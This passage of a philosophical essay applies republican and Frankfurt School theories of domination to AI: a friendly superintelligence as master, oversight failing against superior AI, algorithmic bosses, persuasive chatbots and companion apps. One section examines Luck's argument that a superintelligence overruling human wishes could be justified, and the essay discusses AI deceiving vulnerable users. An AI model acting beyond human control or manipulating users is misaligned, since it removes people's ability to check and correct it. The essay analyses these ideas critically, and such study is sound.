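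Sparrow admits that a machine guaranteed never to want to harm anyone pushes republican ideas to their limits, but he thinks that people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Only a machine that could not act against human interests would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine, and he is unsure whether something that could not form certain desires would be a genuine agent. Making its motives permanent would also be risky, because its idea of human interests might turn out to be wrong.

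The difference between "never would" and "never could" may be smaller than Sparrow suggests. Pettit allows that an inner obstacle can reduce domination if it disables someone as a deep neurosis does. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet are still agents. A superintelligence with a similar incapacity might not be a master. The practical doubt remains, because people would have to trust that the superintelligence had this incapacity without being able to check.

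Ordinary institutions would probably fail to check the power of a superintelligence. Central bankers understand money better than the politicians who oversee them, but the politicians can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that with a superintelligence they would all fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's performance for themselves. The argument assumes an AI that is at least trying to do its job, so making the AI friendly would not remove the problem. Several superintelligences with different aims might check one another, but people would then depend on a balance of power that they could not maintain themselves.

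### Luck's reply

Luck, writing in the same journal, replaces the machine with God to test the premise that a friendly superintelligence would be a master. God could interfere in anyone's choices, no one could overthrow God, and no one could look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should want God not to exist. Many people who would like there to be a God, including some who don't believe in one, will find this hard to accept.

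Luck finds no difference between God and the machine that would mean God does not dominate people. Luck therefore keeps Sparrow's premise about the machine and revises the premise that people should want to be free. In Luck's example, a friendly superintelligence gives humanity such luxury that people become corrupt and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. The machine saves the aliens, but only if it can act against human wishes. Luck concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons.

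The example shows that interference can be justified, which republicans already accept. Police officers may stop a murder, and they answer to courts for how they do it. Luck needs the stronger claim that interference by something no one can check would be acceptable. The story supports this only because every human in it is wrong and the machine is right. People living through it could not tell the rescue from a malfunction, since either way a machine they could not control would be overruling them.

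God is also a more reliable master than a machine would be. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God, whose goodness follows from knowing everything and being perfectly free. A superintelligence's goodness would depend on whether its engineers had done their work properly, and Luck is not confident that it would be the right kind of agent. People can also choose whether to build a superintelligence, whereas they have no choice about whether God exists.

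Luck also draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of good care and intimacy. But children grow up, and courts can take them away from violent parents, whereas humanity might never outgrow a superintelligence. Luck acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

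Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, and Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would reduce human freedom. They disagree about whether the loss of freedom could be worth it. The premise that people should want to be free doesn't settle this, because someone can want freedom and still give some of it up to cure a disease. Sparrow has therefore given a strong reason not to build a superintelligence, but to conclude that no one should build one, he would have to weigh the lost freedom against what it would bring.

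### Dependence on existing systems

Much less capable systems may already dominate people. Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, starts from basic liberties, the choices people need to function as equals in their society. In digital societies, these liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that regulators fail to hold to account. Maas thinks this gives the systems arbitrary power over the people who depend on them. Every citizen has basic liberties, so Maas concludes that AI dominates every citizen of such a society.

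Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients see a specialist first. A patient near the bottom of the list cannot challenge her position, her doctor cannot explain it, and the developer can change the ranking with an update. Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, traces domination in sectors such as healthcare to who makes the decisions, the technical limits of the systems, and social structures that strengthen developers and weaken users.

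Dependence alone is not domination. A household depends on its electricity company, but the company has little power over the household if the law requires it to supply everyone who pays. Maas's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that regulation is ineffective, which may be true of one system or country and false of another. The patient's position would be much stronger if she could have a second doctor review the ranking and overrule it. Exposure also varies widely, since someone whose medical care depends on an algorithm has more to fear than someone who uses one to choose films.

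*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the republican account to advertising and social media. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements on other devices might reveal the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. The example is weak because no one at the advertising company is trying to spoil the proposal, and Hamilton follows Pettit in holding that interference is unjust only when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices.

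His examples of executives' decisions are stronger. Elon Musk's company X complied with demands from Turkey's political leaders to censor some posts before an important election, and the Turkish voters affected had no authority over that decision. When Victor Miller built a chatbot to run for mayor, OpenAI ended the bid by cutting off his access. OpenAI may have been right, but it decided who could stand in an election without answering to the voters. Both companies knew they had this power and could use it at will.

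Hamilton also argues that social media algorithms dominate users by shaping what they think, whether or not this has radicalised anyone. He acknowledges recent research that casts doubt on some fears about radicalisation. On the republican account, his argument does not require evidence of past harm, but it does require evidence that changing a feed could change people's beliefs, because a company cannot dominate people through a power it does not have. Experiments on persuasion are therefore relevant even if the systems tested have never misled a voter.

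Hamilton argues that the freedom to delete an account does not protect users from domination, because avoiding data collection altogether would mean giving up much of the internet, including tools that people need for work. Anyone who left would also still be governed by politicians elected by people who stayed. This second argument is harder to rebut, since no individual can opt out of the effects of other people's votes. Newspapers and television have influenced votes for much longer, and Hamilton accepts that the same criticism may apply to them.

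Smaller checks can help. Hamilton's examples are buttons that tell a platform to show less of something and Apple's setting for refusing app tracking. These give users some power of their own, although the companies that provide them can usually remove them.

### The system, the company or the structure

The patient near the bottom of the list might blame the ranking system, its developer, or a health service that left her with no alternative. Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents can dominate. Lovett writes that "to be dominated is to have a master", and a master may be a person or an organised group. A company easily qualifies because it can make and carry out decisions as a group.

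It is less clear that an AI system can itself dominate people. According to Hamilton, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram hold that algorithms cannot dominate because they have no will. They add that rule by algorithm might reduce domination, because it leaves less room for an official's bad mood or prejudice. But they recognise that a bank's lending algorithm may transmit the will of the people who made it, so citizens must be able to influence and challenge it. As in the debate over whether machines can manipulate, the answer depends largely on what counts as having a will or an intention. Sparrow's superintelligence would have goals and pursue them against resistance, so it would be odd to say that it cannot dominate because it lacks a will.

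Pettit adds that dominators must know about their power, because people cannot choose to use a power they don't know they have. A company that never tested whether its chatbot could talk users out of their savings would therefore not dominate them through that ability, but a more careful company that ran the test might. The natural way to avoid rewarding ignorance is to treat a power that a company could easily discover as one it nearly has.

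Other philosophers think that social structures dominate people too. Nineteenth-century labour republicans argued that workers who own no land or tools must work for a boss. They are unfree before they have met one, so no particular boss can explain their lack of freedom. Dorothea Gädeke holds that one person dominates another only where laws and customs give them unequal standing, and that those laws and customs also dominate people who have no individual master. A woman in a patriarchal society may avoid every man who could control her and still live by rules she had no voice in making. Rafeeq Hasan goes further and claims that individuals as such never dominate.

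Defenders of the agent-only view reply that structures make domination possible but do not themselves dominate anyone. Pettit accepts the term "structural domination" for cases where poverty or sexist norms more or less ensure that some people will be under others' control. The remaining disagreement is partly about words, but it affects who owes the victim a justification, because a person can demand one from a company but a market or a custom cannot give one.

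Automated influence is the use of AI to target people with content based on their data. Looking only at its individual victims can be misleading. Suppose a platform adjusts its feed and changes the vote of one user in 500. Hardly anyone has much of a personal complaint, because the chance that the platform changed their own vote is tiny. Across ten million voters, however, it has changed 20,000 votes, which could decide a close election. Some philosophers call this stochastic manipulation. They also point out that combining people's data, which is worth almost nothing individually, gives a few companies knowledge and power that no public body shares.

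This is a good reason to judge the whole arrangement rather than one user's experience of it, but it doesn't show that the arrangement itself dominates anyone. In the example, the platform's managers hold power over the voters as a community. The case for purely structural domination is stronger where no one could change the outcome, for example if every platform had to maximise attention or go out of business.

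### Workers with an algorithm for a boss

The encyclopedia's entry on domination compares the position of modern warehouse and delivery workers to having a master. In workplaces that the economist Yanis Varoufakis describes, algorithms assign the work, set the standard of efficiency, and dismiss or cut the hours of workers who fall short. Workers usually cannot contest these decisions. *OpenCourier* (2025), a proposal for community-owned delivery platforms, likewise describes couriers as having little influence over their tasks, their pay or how to seek redress, all of which the platform's operators can control.

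Suppose an algorithm halves a courier's hours because roadworks made her late for a week. No manager chose to punish her, and no one answers her complaint. She has at least as much reason to be afraid as she would under a bad-tempered foreman, and she can't use flattery to protect herself from the algorithm.

On the agent-only view, her master is the company. It can restore her hours or change the rules whenever it likes, so it has the doorkeeper's power even if no manager has ever heard of her. This seems right as long as someone at the company can override the system. If the managers had lost that ability, or a distant supplier ran the software, it would be harder to say who her master was. She may also have several masters. *Constructing Algorithmic Authority* (2025), a study of live-streaming work in China, examines agencies that mediate between platforms and performers and help shape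 how algorithmic control works in practice.

The structural view explains why she doesn't leave. If every delivery firm uses similar software and she cannot earn a living another way, changing employers would barely change her situation. Lovett's early theory also made domination depend partly on how hard it is to leave a relationship, so an agent-only theory can recognise this difficulty without claiming that the labour market itself dominates her.

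Lovett's and Pettit's ideas of a check on power would lead to different reforms. Under Lovett's procedural view, the company could reduce its domination by publishing the rules, applying them consistently and giving up its power to change them overnight. An algorithm might apply such rules more reliably than a foreman would. But the rules could still be harsh, and the couriers would have had no part in writing them. Under Pettit's view, the couriers would need a share of control, which the community-owned platforms in *OpenCourier* could provide. Under either reform, the courier would need to be able to appeal to someone with the authority to restore her hours.

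### Is every gifted talker a tyrant?

If an unchecked ability to interfere is enough for domination, then domination may be far too common. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman points out that a persuasive person could talk gullible people out of their savings. He would be interfering with them by misrepresenting their options, and he has the ability to do this whether or not he ever uses it. On a simple reading of the republican account, he dominates every gullible person he meets, and a state that wanted to minimise domination would have a reason to make him less eloquent. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination", because domination is no longer a serious charge if it applies to almost everyone.

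Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference as domination. The honest talker then dominates no one, and neither does a company whose highly persuasive AI has never tried to mislead anyone. Regulators could concentrate on what the AI does, for example by checking its conversations for false claims and manipulative cues. But by this definition, the kindly slaveholder doesn't dominate his slaves either. The philosopher Victoria Costa adds that a man would not count as dominating his wife if she has avoided his interference by keeping him happy. Similarly, a company that could turn a trusted chatbot against its users at any moment would not count as dominating them until it did so.

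Gädeke's solution is to look for unequal status. She imagines a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. He has power over the slaveholder for a few minutes, but society still treats him as property, so it would be perverse to call him the dominator. The gifted talker also has only a temporary advantage over people who are otherwise his equals. On this view, a persuasive AI is most worrying where it speaks for an institution with authority over people, such as a benefits office that can stop their payments, or where its owner sets the terms and users have no say.

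Status matters to domination but cannot fully explain it. A criminal gang might use an AI to talk thousands of pensioners out of their savings, and the victims would be in its power even though no law or custom ranked the gang above them. Hasan accepts that a gangster who demands protection money does not dominate, because no one regards his demands as legitimate. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that ruled by force alone would not dominate humanity, and few people would find that use of the word helpful.

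A better solution is to ask whether effective sanctions make the power too risky to use. The talker could still cheat someone, but he could face a fraud charge, a lawsuit and neighbours who warn others about him. Lovett calls a potential abuser "ignorable" when such penalties give people good reason not to worry about him. On this view, the slaveholder still counts as dominating, because the law lets him whip people without penalty, and the state doesn't have to make anyone less eloquent.

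Sanctions work less well against a highly persuasive AI. Its conversations are private, each victim sees only their own, and people often cannot tell which of its claims are false. The AI has no reputation among neighbours and cannot go to prison. The company that runs it can lose customers or pay a fine, but only if someone discovers what happened. An AI does leave a written record, which makes it easier to police than a con man in this respect. At present the company usually holds that record, so investigators would need access to it for sanctions to be effective.

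The reliability of the persuasion also matters. The philosopher Christopher McCammon reserves the term "domination" for power that can stop people from pursuing their aims whatever their own motives and reasons. An ordinary speaker lacks this power because most people can walk away or say no. Current chatbots also lack it over most people, because their average effect on opinion is limited and fades. But a few people might do almost anything a chatbot suggested, even if the average effect is small. A company that could identify those people and mislead them without risk of punishment would already have a master's power over them.

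## Domination through people's own wants

Nadia packs orders in a warehouse on late shifts. By the time she gets home her friends are asleep, and on her days off she is usually too tired to see them. She pays £15 a month for a companion app and talks to it every night. Suppose the company behind the app never misleads her, inspectors check its records, and she can cancel whenever she likes. On the republican account, the company does not dominate her, and she says she is content.

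The critical theorists of the Frankfurt School would still suspect domination. Their central question was why people accept, and even enjoy, a social order that works against them. The app helps her bear a life that she might otherwise try to change, and her employer benefits from that even if nobody planned it.

Marx had expected industrial workers to lead a revolution. But German workers showed little sign of wanting one, and many turned to fascism when mass unemployment came, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) recounts. The Institute for Social Research, founded in Frankfurt in 1923, combined Marx's account of the economy with Freud's account of the mind to explain the workers' behavior. Most of its leading members were Jewish and went into exile under the Nazis. In the United States, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno came to think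 that films and advertising could produce conformity with far less violence.

### The pleasure of obeying

In 1936 Erich Fromm, a psychoanalyst at the institute, suggested that some people enjoy obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his list of the drives behind the authoritarian character, which begins with "the pleasure of obedience, submission, and the surrender of one's personality". The list also includes sympathy with the powerful and aggression against the defenceless. A clerk of this type who is humiliated by his manager admires the manager and mistreats the trainee.

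The institute's researchers thought that people feel powerless when irrational forces seem to govern the world, and that submitting to a strong leader relieves the feeling. Nadia has some reason to see the world this way, because software sets her shifts and no one explains them. If her companion began telling her when to sleep and whether to forgive her sister, she might find it restful to obey. Some users who called Claude "Master" may have felt something similar.

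But Fromm's idea doesn't fit most users of companion apps well. The apps agree with nearly everything their users say, which leaders rarely do. Nadia doesn't take orders from her app, and if it helps keep her in her job, it does so by being pleasant.

### Culture from a factory

Horkheimer and Adorno looked for part of the cause in reason itself. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, circulated in 1944 and published in 1947, they argued that people had used reason to free themselves from fear, but that a narrow form of reason had come to rule them. This instrumental reason finds efficient means to an end without asking whether the end is worth pursuing. Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, describe it as the early school's main concept for understanding domination.

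For example, the software in Nadia's warehouse finds the quickest route between shelves. It ignores her evenings unless someone gives them a value, and no one at the company has much reason to. The designers of her app can likewise find out which tone brings users back without asking whether coming back is good for them. Nobody has to be stupid or cruel for this to happen. The invented app that fed Priya gossip had the same fault, because clicks were the only goal its designers had given it.

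*The Culture Industry* (Adorno and Horkheimer, 1944), a chapter of the same book, describes film studios and radio networks that produce culture the way factories produce cars. Adorno and Horkheimer preferred the term "culture industry" to "mass culture" because the masses do not make this culture themselves. They argue that the industry has helped to form the wants that studios say they satisfy, so the public's approval is "a part of the system and not an excuse for it".

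They also call amusement "the prolongation of work". People seek it to escape mechanical labour and recover the strength for more, but the amusement is so repetitive that it resembles the job. It also doesn't deliver what the posters promise, which they compare to a restaurant where "the diner must be satisfied with the menu".

Nadia's app restores her for the next shift. The image of the menu also has some experimental support, since the warm companions in the four-week British study cheered people up briefly without relieving their loneliness. The claim about manufactured wants fits Nadia less well, because she was lonely before she heard of the app, and its makers have at most taught her to want this remedy.

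Adorno and Horkheimer contrasted the telephone, which lets each caller speak, with the radio, which sends everyone the same programmes and gives them no way to answer. Nadia's companion, unlike the radio, answers her, and no one else has the same conversation. Personal attention could still be a form of standardisation. Adorno and Horkheimer noted that market researchers already sorted consumers by income so that the industry could offer something to every type, and they thought the differences between Chrysler's cars and General Motors' were mostly illusory. But this comparison understates how far Nadia can steer the conversation, for example by asking her companion about employment law.

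Some users grieved when Replika merely removed a feature from its companions, which casts doubt on Adorno and Horkheimer's prediction that people would probably not miss most cinemas and radio stations much if they closed. Adorno and Horkheimer also acknowledged that a housewife might value the dark cinema as a refuge where nobody watched her for a few hours. Nadia may value her hour with the app for the same reason.

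### More restraint than life requires

Freud held that civilisation depends on repression, because people who followed every impulse could not live or work together. Herbert Marcuse agreed that some repression is unavoidable but thought Freud had overlooked how much of it serves the powerful. In *Eros and Civilization*, Marcuse (1955) therefore distinguishes basic repression, the restraint that any human society needs, from surplus repression, the additional restraint that social domination imposes.

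The distinction depends on what Marcuse means by domination. A group dominates when it uses its power to keep itself in a privileged position, whereas someone with rational authority uses knowledge to run a task for everyone's benefit, as a surgeon does in an operating theatre. Scarcity is real, and people must work to overcome it, but Marcuse argues that dominant groups have always decided who does the work and who gets the results.

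He divides an ordinary day into ten hours for work and travel, ten for sleep and meals, and four left over. If Nadia works eight hours and travels for two, but the warehouse's new robots mean that five-hour shifts would meet everyone's needs, her other three hours of work are surplus repression. The five-hour figure is invented, and finding a real one would require somebody to decide what everyone needs.

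The long working day also controls her free time, even though no one supervises it. She is too tired for a choir or a union meeting, so she wants something that takes little effort. Marcuse thought that the happiness people find in these few hours enables them to carry on working, and so helps to maintain the arrangement that leaves them so little free time. He thought that if surplus repression ended, people would still work, but their lives would no longer be organised as instruments of labour.

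### True and false needs

Nadia's wish for the app may be what Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, calls a false need. False needs are those that particular social interests impose on people and that perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery or injustice. He says they include most wishes to relax, have fun and consume in the ways advertisements suggest. In his view, only the needs for food, clothing and housing have an unqualified claim to be met.

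Marcuse judges whether a need is false by its effects. Nadia really wants the app and enjoys it, but if it helps to keep her and her colleagues in a routine that makes them lonely, the need for it is false, however much they enjoy it. Social influence alone doesn't make a need false, since Marcuse thinks that society shapes every need beyond the biological level. The fox in Aesop's fable merely adapts to grapes it cannot reach, whereas a false need helps to keep people from getting what they lack.

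Marcuse says that people must decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but only once they are free enough for the answer to be their own. Until then, no tribunal may decide for them. On this view, officials may not confiscate Nadia's app for her own good, but no one can yet judge whether her need is false.

Adorno's version is easier to apply. Reeves and Sinnicks (2023), in *Totally Administered Heteronomy*, explain that he saw needs as mixtures of truth and falsehood. Nadia's need for company is real, but her circumstances have led her to seek it from something that may not provide it. Adorno also thought that nobody can list true needs by observation, so critics should start with the suffering that a society causes. For Nadia, they would start with her tiredness and loneliness, which she can confirm, rather than judging her pleasures.

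### Satisfaction that drains away protest

Marcuse's best-known explanation of how pleasure can make people submissive is repressive desublimation, in which people easily satisfy their desires in ways that stop those desires from leading to protest. The term comes from Freud's idea of sublimation, in which people redirect a forbidden impulse into something society accepts, such as art.

Marcuse argues that sublimation has a benefit, because people who cannot have what they want remain aware of what they have given up and may express it in works that condemn the society around them. In Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, for example, love is absolute and cannot be reconciled with respectable life. An affluent society can lift many of the old prohibitions and sell satisfaction directly. Marcuse concludes that "pleasure, thus adjusted, generates submission", because people feel less tension between what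 they desire and what society permits, and so have less reason to object to anything.

He also thinks that the pleasure narrows. He compares making love in a meadow with making love in a car. In the meadow, the surroundings become part of the experience, but in the car, desire shrinks to sex alone and grows more intense. He says modern fiction about sex is more daring than Tolstoy's but perfectly harmless, because nothing in it conflicts with the society that sells it. In his view, Emma Bovary's story, in Flaubert's novel, could be a tragedy only because she had no psychoanalyst to treat her.

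Nadia's loneliness once made her long for things like old friends, free evenings and someone's arm around her. Any of these longings could have led her to complain about her shifts. Now an AI companion offers her tenderness at eleven at night, and sexual conversation if she wants it. No one forbids her anything, so she has nothing to rebel against. She longs only for an hour on the phone, and she no longer connects that longing with her rota.

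This account may fit Nadia, but it assumes that without the app her frustration would have led her to protest. Lonely people often withdraw instead. Marcuse warned that the unhappiness beneath people's apparent contentment could feed a new fascism, so frustration does not reliably lead to good politics. The app might even help Nadia protest, if feeling heard at night gave her the energy to speak up at work.

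### Power without a visible master

The political theorist Steven Lukes, writing outside the Frankfurt School, offered a theory that helps connect these ideas with republicanism. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he described three dimensions of power. The first is winning an open conflict, as when Nadia's colleagues ask for shorter shifts and the managers refuse. The second is controlling the agenda, as when the managers keep shift lengths from being discussed at staff meetings. The third is shaping what people want, so that nobody asks for shorter shifts and no conflict arises.

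Lukes agrees with Marcuse that power can work through people's own wants, and like the republicans he looks for someone who holds the power and can be held responsible for it. Workers who never complain may simply like their shifts. On his theory, then, a critic who claims that someone has used the third dimension of power over Nadia has to say what she would want without that influence.

The Frankfurt School needs no such powerful individual. The table compares its idea of domination with the republican one.

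| | Republican view | Frankfurt School view |
|---|---|---|
| What dominates people | A person or group with unchecked power, or on some accounts a social structure | A social order that benefits some groups, whether or not anyone directs it |
| Why they comply | Someone could interfere with them if they did not | They want what the order offers |
| Typical signs | Anxiety and flattery | Contentment, and difficulty imagining anything else |
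| In Nadia's life | Her employer can change her hours without explanation | The app makes those hours bearable |
| Remedy | Effective checks on power | Changes to work, culture and technology that let people form other wants |

Someone can suffer either kind of domination without the other. A slave who hates his kindly owner and dreams of escape has a master in the republican sense, but nobody has captured his desires. In Nadia's case, the app company has captured her desires, but good regulation keeps it from being her master in that sense. Captured desires also raise a difficulty for Philip Pettit's view that people are free if they share control of the power over them. Marcuse writes that "free election of masters does not abolish the masters or the slaves". If the social order has shaped what voters want, they may use their share of control to preserve it.

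Someone does benefit, since Marcuse's definition of domination involves someone protecting a privileged position, but he thought the people responsible had become hard to find. *The New Flesh* (Simpson and Sima, 2025) quotes his remark that the source of exploitation disappears behind a "facade of objective rationality". If Nadia complained about her hours, her supervisor could blame the software, the company could blame its competitors, and the competitors could blame customers who want parcels by morning. Each would be partly right, and she would have no one to be angry with.

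### From the cinema to the chatbot

Critical theorists after Marcuse mostly neglected technology, according to Delanty and Harris. Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the school's second generation, treated technology as a way of controlling nature, separate from the conversations through which people reach agreement. Delanty and Harris think social media has made this view untenable, and chatbots make it even harder to defend.

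Their close reading of the early texts shows that the first generation objected to the use of technology for domination but did not want to return to a world without machines. They also think recent writing on technocratic power largely confirms the school's picture of instrumental reason spreading everywhere, but they are judging other people's work and offer no new data.

Their most useful example is the washing machine, a typical product of industrial capitalism that also freed people, mostly women, from hours of drudgery. Nadia's companion app does less well by this standard because it fills what little free time she has.

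Reeves and Sinnicks apply Adorno's ideas to digital business, arguing that employers use algorithms to monitor their staff minute by minute, entertainment companies make leisure as regimented as work, and social media damages public debate. Their strongest argument is that markets respond only to wants that people can pay to satisfy. Nadia can afford £15 a month for a companion but cannot buy free evenings for herself and her friends, so the market offers her a subscription for her loneliness. The argument is convincing even if nobody has distorted her desires.

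Reeves and Sinnicks make the larger claim that people adapt to a harsh society so thoroughly that they stop feeling any conflict with it. They say they cannot fully defend Adorno's position in one article, but they count it in his favour that he offers a single explanation for what has happened to work, leisure and politics. However, cheap sensors, competition for advertising and political polarisation could have produced these changes separately.

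Drawing on Marcuse, Simpson and Sima argue that the internet stimulates a desire for close contact with other people, promises to satisfy it, and then undermines the conditions for satisfying it. They cite surveys in which between two-thirds and three-quarters of young Americans reported feeling lonely. They also mention a young man who killed himself after becoming romantically attached to an AI companion.

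The surveys show widespread loneliness among heavy internet users, but they don't show that the internet caused it. One death, however terrible, cannot show how companions affect most users. Randomised experiments are better evidence, but they support only part of the argument. In the four-week study, warm companions left people wanting more AI companionship but no less lonely, which resembles a promise that stimulates desire without satisfying it. But the 21-day trial found no social harm, which counts against the claim that companions undermine human contact, at least within three weeks.

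The internet began as an American military research network, and in 1995 the government handed its public backbone to private telecommunications firms. Simpson and Sima think that the calculating outlook of its founders survives in dating apps that give users statistics on their romantic successes and failures. They also cite Facebook's forerunner, which asked Harvard students to rank women by their looks. These cases show that some companies treat intimacy as something to measure and sell, but not that the network's military origins are the reason, since people also use it to run free encyclopedias and support groups.

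*Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys*, an essay first published by the magazine Jacobin in April 2026 and republished by ZNetwork, extends the worry to politics. It draws on Kant, Marx and Slavoj Žižek rather than the Frankfurt School, but its conclusion is close to Marcuse's. It argues that workers can feel when they are being treated badly at work because they bring their own history and expectations to the job, and that political action starts from this discontent. A chatbot has no experience of its own and draws on what other people have written. If workers let it interpret their lives, they may gradually lose the ability to sense that something is wrong.

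The essay offers little evidence for this. It cites an MIT study that found less brain activity in regular chatbot users, but brain activity doesn't measure political discontent. It also points out that language models have associated nurses with women and scientists with men. This shows that a model can repeat old prejudices, but models also learn from Marx, strike leaflets and the speeches of suffragettes.

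The British petition experiments showed that chatbots can encourage political action, but this only partly answers ZNetwork's essay, which is about whether people can still form grievances of their own. Someone else had written the petitions, and the researchers had told the models to promote them.

Flattery could make a worker more or less likely to act on a complaint. If Nadia told her companion that her rota was unfair, it would probably agree, which might strengthen her complaint, just as flattery made people surer of themselves in the experiment on quarrels. Or she might feel that someone had finally listened, and take the complaint no further. Researchers could find out which effect is more common by giving some workers in similar warehouses free access to a companion app and others a different pastime. After six months they could count how many in each group had asked for different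 hours, joined a union or left. If Marcuse's theory is right, fewer workers in the group with the app would have done so.

### Technology built for other purposes

Some members of the Frankfurt School and its circle hoped that technology could help free people. In a 1936 essay, Walter Benjamin argued photography and film were destroying the "aura" of art, the authority that comes from the presence of a unique original. He welcomed this, because art that anyone could see anywhere no longer depended on tradition, and crowds might use it for political ends. Adorno thought Benjamin underestimated how easily companies could turn the same inventions into profitable entertainment. But Adorno later saw some progressive uses for radio, and after the war he gave radio talks that were arguably meant to teach listeners to think for themselves.

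Benjamin's argument applies to AI. Nadia's companion can explain her employment contract at midnight, which once required a lawyer or a well-informed friend. Whether it does depends on what she asks and what the company has trained it to do.

Marcuse called computers instruments of political manipulation, but he did not reject machines. In *One-Dimensional Man* he describes the power of the machine as the stored-up power of human beings and says it could become the basis of a new freedom. He later wrote that science and technology would first have to change their direction and goals.

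Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who studied under Marcuse, has given this hope a more practical form. He argues that the design of a technology reflects the interests of those who had a say in it, so it can change when other people gain a say. One of his examples is Minitel, a network whose terminals the French telephone service distributed to households in the 1980s. The planners intended it mainly for looking up information, but users turned it into a way of talking to strangers, often in search of romance. This supports Feenberg's claim that users can change what a technology is for. It also supports Adorno's reply to Benjamin, because businesses soon made a lot of money from its erotic chat lines.

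Simpson and Sima think a better internet would have different owners and the more modest purpose of helping people meet in person rather than replacing those meetings. An app like this could put Nadia in touch with others on late shifts who want company, suggest a breakfast after work, and end the conversation once she had made a plan. A firm that depends on subscriptions would lose money whenever this worked, so a cooperative or a public service might be more willing to build it.

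Even the best app could not change Nadia's rota. Her employer would have to do that, by using its robots to shorten the working day without cutting her pay. If she had free evenings and friends who were awake, she might cancel her subscription within a month. She might also keep it, and that choice would be much better evidence of what she wants than her subscription is now.

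## Objections to reading AI influence as domination through desire

Nadia's companion app makes her late shifts at the warehouse easier to bear. To conclude that the app helps to dominate her, a critic in the tradition of the Frankfurt School needs an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems shape what their users want.
2. Wants formed in this way are not truly the users' own, or are not good for them.
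3. These wants keep users obedient to a social order that harms them.
4. Influence of this kind is domination.

Someone could accept that AI shapes what people want but deny that this harms them, or accept the harm but deny that it has anything to do with obedience. Philosophers have long raised similar doubts about theories of ideology, the Marxist term for ideas that help sustain an unjust society. Sally Haslanger, drawing on Robin Celikates, describes three challenges for critics of an ideology, who have to say what standard they are using, how they know better than the people they criticise, and what their theory explains.

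### How much has AI changed what people want?

Experiments support a modest version of the claim that AI shapes what people want. In the four-week trials, warm companions left people wanting more AI companionship than cold ones did, and people who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT became more willing to confide in an AI. But there is much less evidence that AI changes what people want from their jobs or governments, and a worker who has grown fond of her AI companion may want shorter shifts as much as she did before.

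The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a general reason to expect small effects. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much harder to mislead than critics of propaganda assume. Anyone who believed whatever they heard would be easy to exploit, so humans evolved to compare messages with what they already believe, and to consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier thinks that election campaigns, advertising and even Nazi propaganda changed far fewer minds than their reputations suggest, and worked best on people who were already inclined to agree.

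Mercier's argument is mainly about messages, but Nadia's companion can change what she wants without telling her anything she would think to check. She comes to want its company through habit and enjoyment. A warm chatbot also gives the signs of goodwill that people use to decide whom to trust. However, people can also resist changes to what they want. In the farewell experiment, most people left within about a minute, no matter how their companions pleaded.

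Experiments may also miss the largest influence, because they compare people who use an AI with people who don't but live in the same society. If AI has changed what everyone expects from a friend or an evening off, the two groups will look alike. This is a good explanation of why evidence might be missing, but it isn't evidence of that influence. Researchers could look for it by comparing places where companion apps became popular at different times. Until someone does, the safest version of the premise is that AI modestly changes what some people want over a few weeks, and mostly makes them want more AI.

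### Who may call a want false?

A want can be someone's own and still be bad for them, like a smoker's wish for a cigarette, or come from someone else and be good, like a love of music that a pupil picks up from a teacher. Marcuse called some wants "false needs", which raises the question of who may decide which wants are false.

In *On Marcuse* (1969), an essay for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected to Marcuse's recent argument in *An Essay on Liberation* that people's present needs stood in the way of a free society. MacIntyre replied that if most people cannot feel their true needs, a minority, including Marcuse, will have to voice those needs for them. He compared this to the Soviet Union, where a minority had re-educated a passive majority in the name of liberating it. He thought people have to free themselves, and that "the only education that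 liberates is self-education".

Marcuse denied that he wanted rule by an elite. *Marcusean Dialectics on the Ontology of a False Condition* (2022) quotes a passage from *Repressive Tolerance* in which he describes the alternative to the present system as "the struggle for a real democracy". But he also says radical minorities will first have to break a "tyranny by the majority". This doesn't answer MacIntyre, because the minorities would be acting before the majority had agreed.

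MacIntyre's objection is strongest against people who would act on such judgements. If officials limited Nadia to thirty minutes a night because they thought her need was false, they would be treating her like a child. The objection is weaker against someone who merely thinks the app is bad for her. Michael Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, points out that people judge themselves this way all the time, when they decide they were wrong to think or feel as they did. If Nadia can say this about herself, a friend can suggest it to her, though the friend should then give her reasons.

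According to *Reconstructing alienation*, Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in the Frankfurt School's tradition, wants to answer a liberal question about whether there can be objective evidence that something is wrong with people's lives when they see nothing wrong. In *Re-thinking ideology* (2008), she describes the criticism of ideology as immanent, meaning that it develops its standards from the problems and contradictions of the society it criticizes.

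A critic of Nadia's app could therefore start with its advertisements. If the company promises to make lonely people less lonely, the critic can hold it to that promise without listing people's true needs. The British companion study suggests that such apps may not make them less lonely. But this approach is less useful against a company that promises only an enjoyable hour and provides one.

### Learning where a want came from

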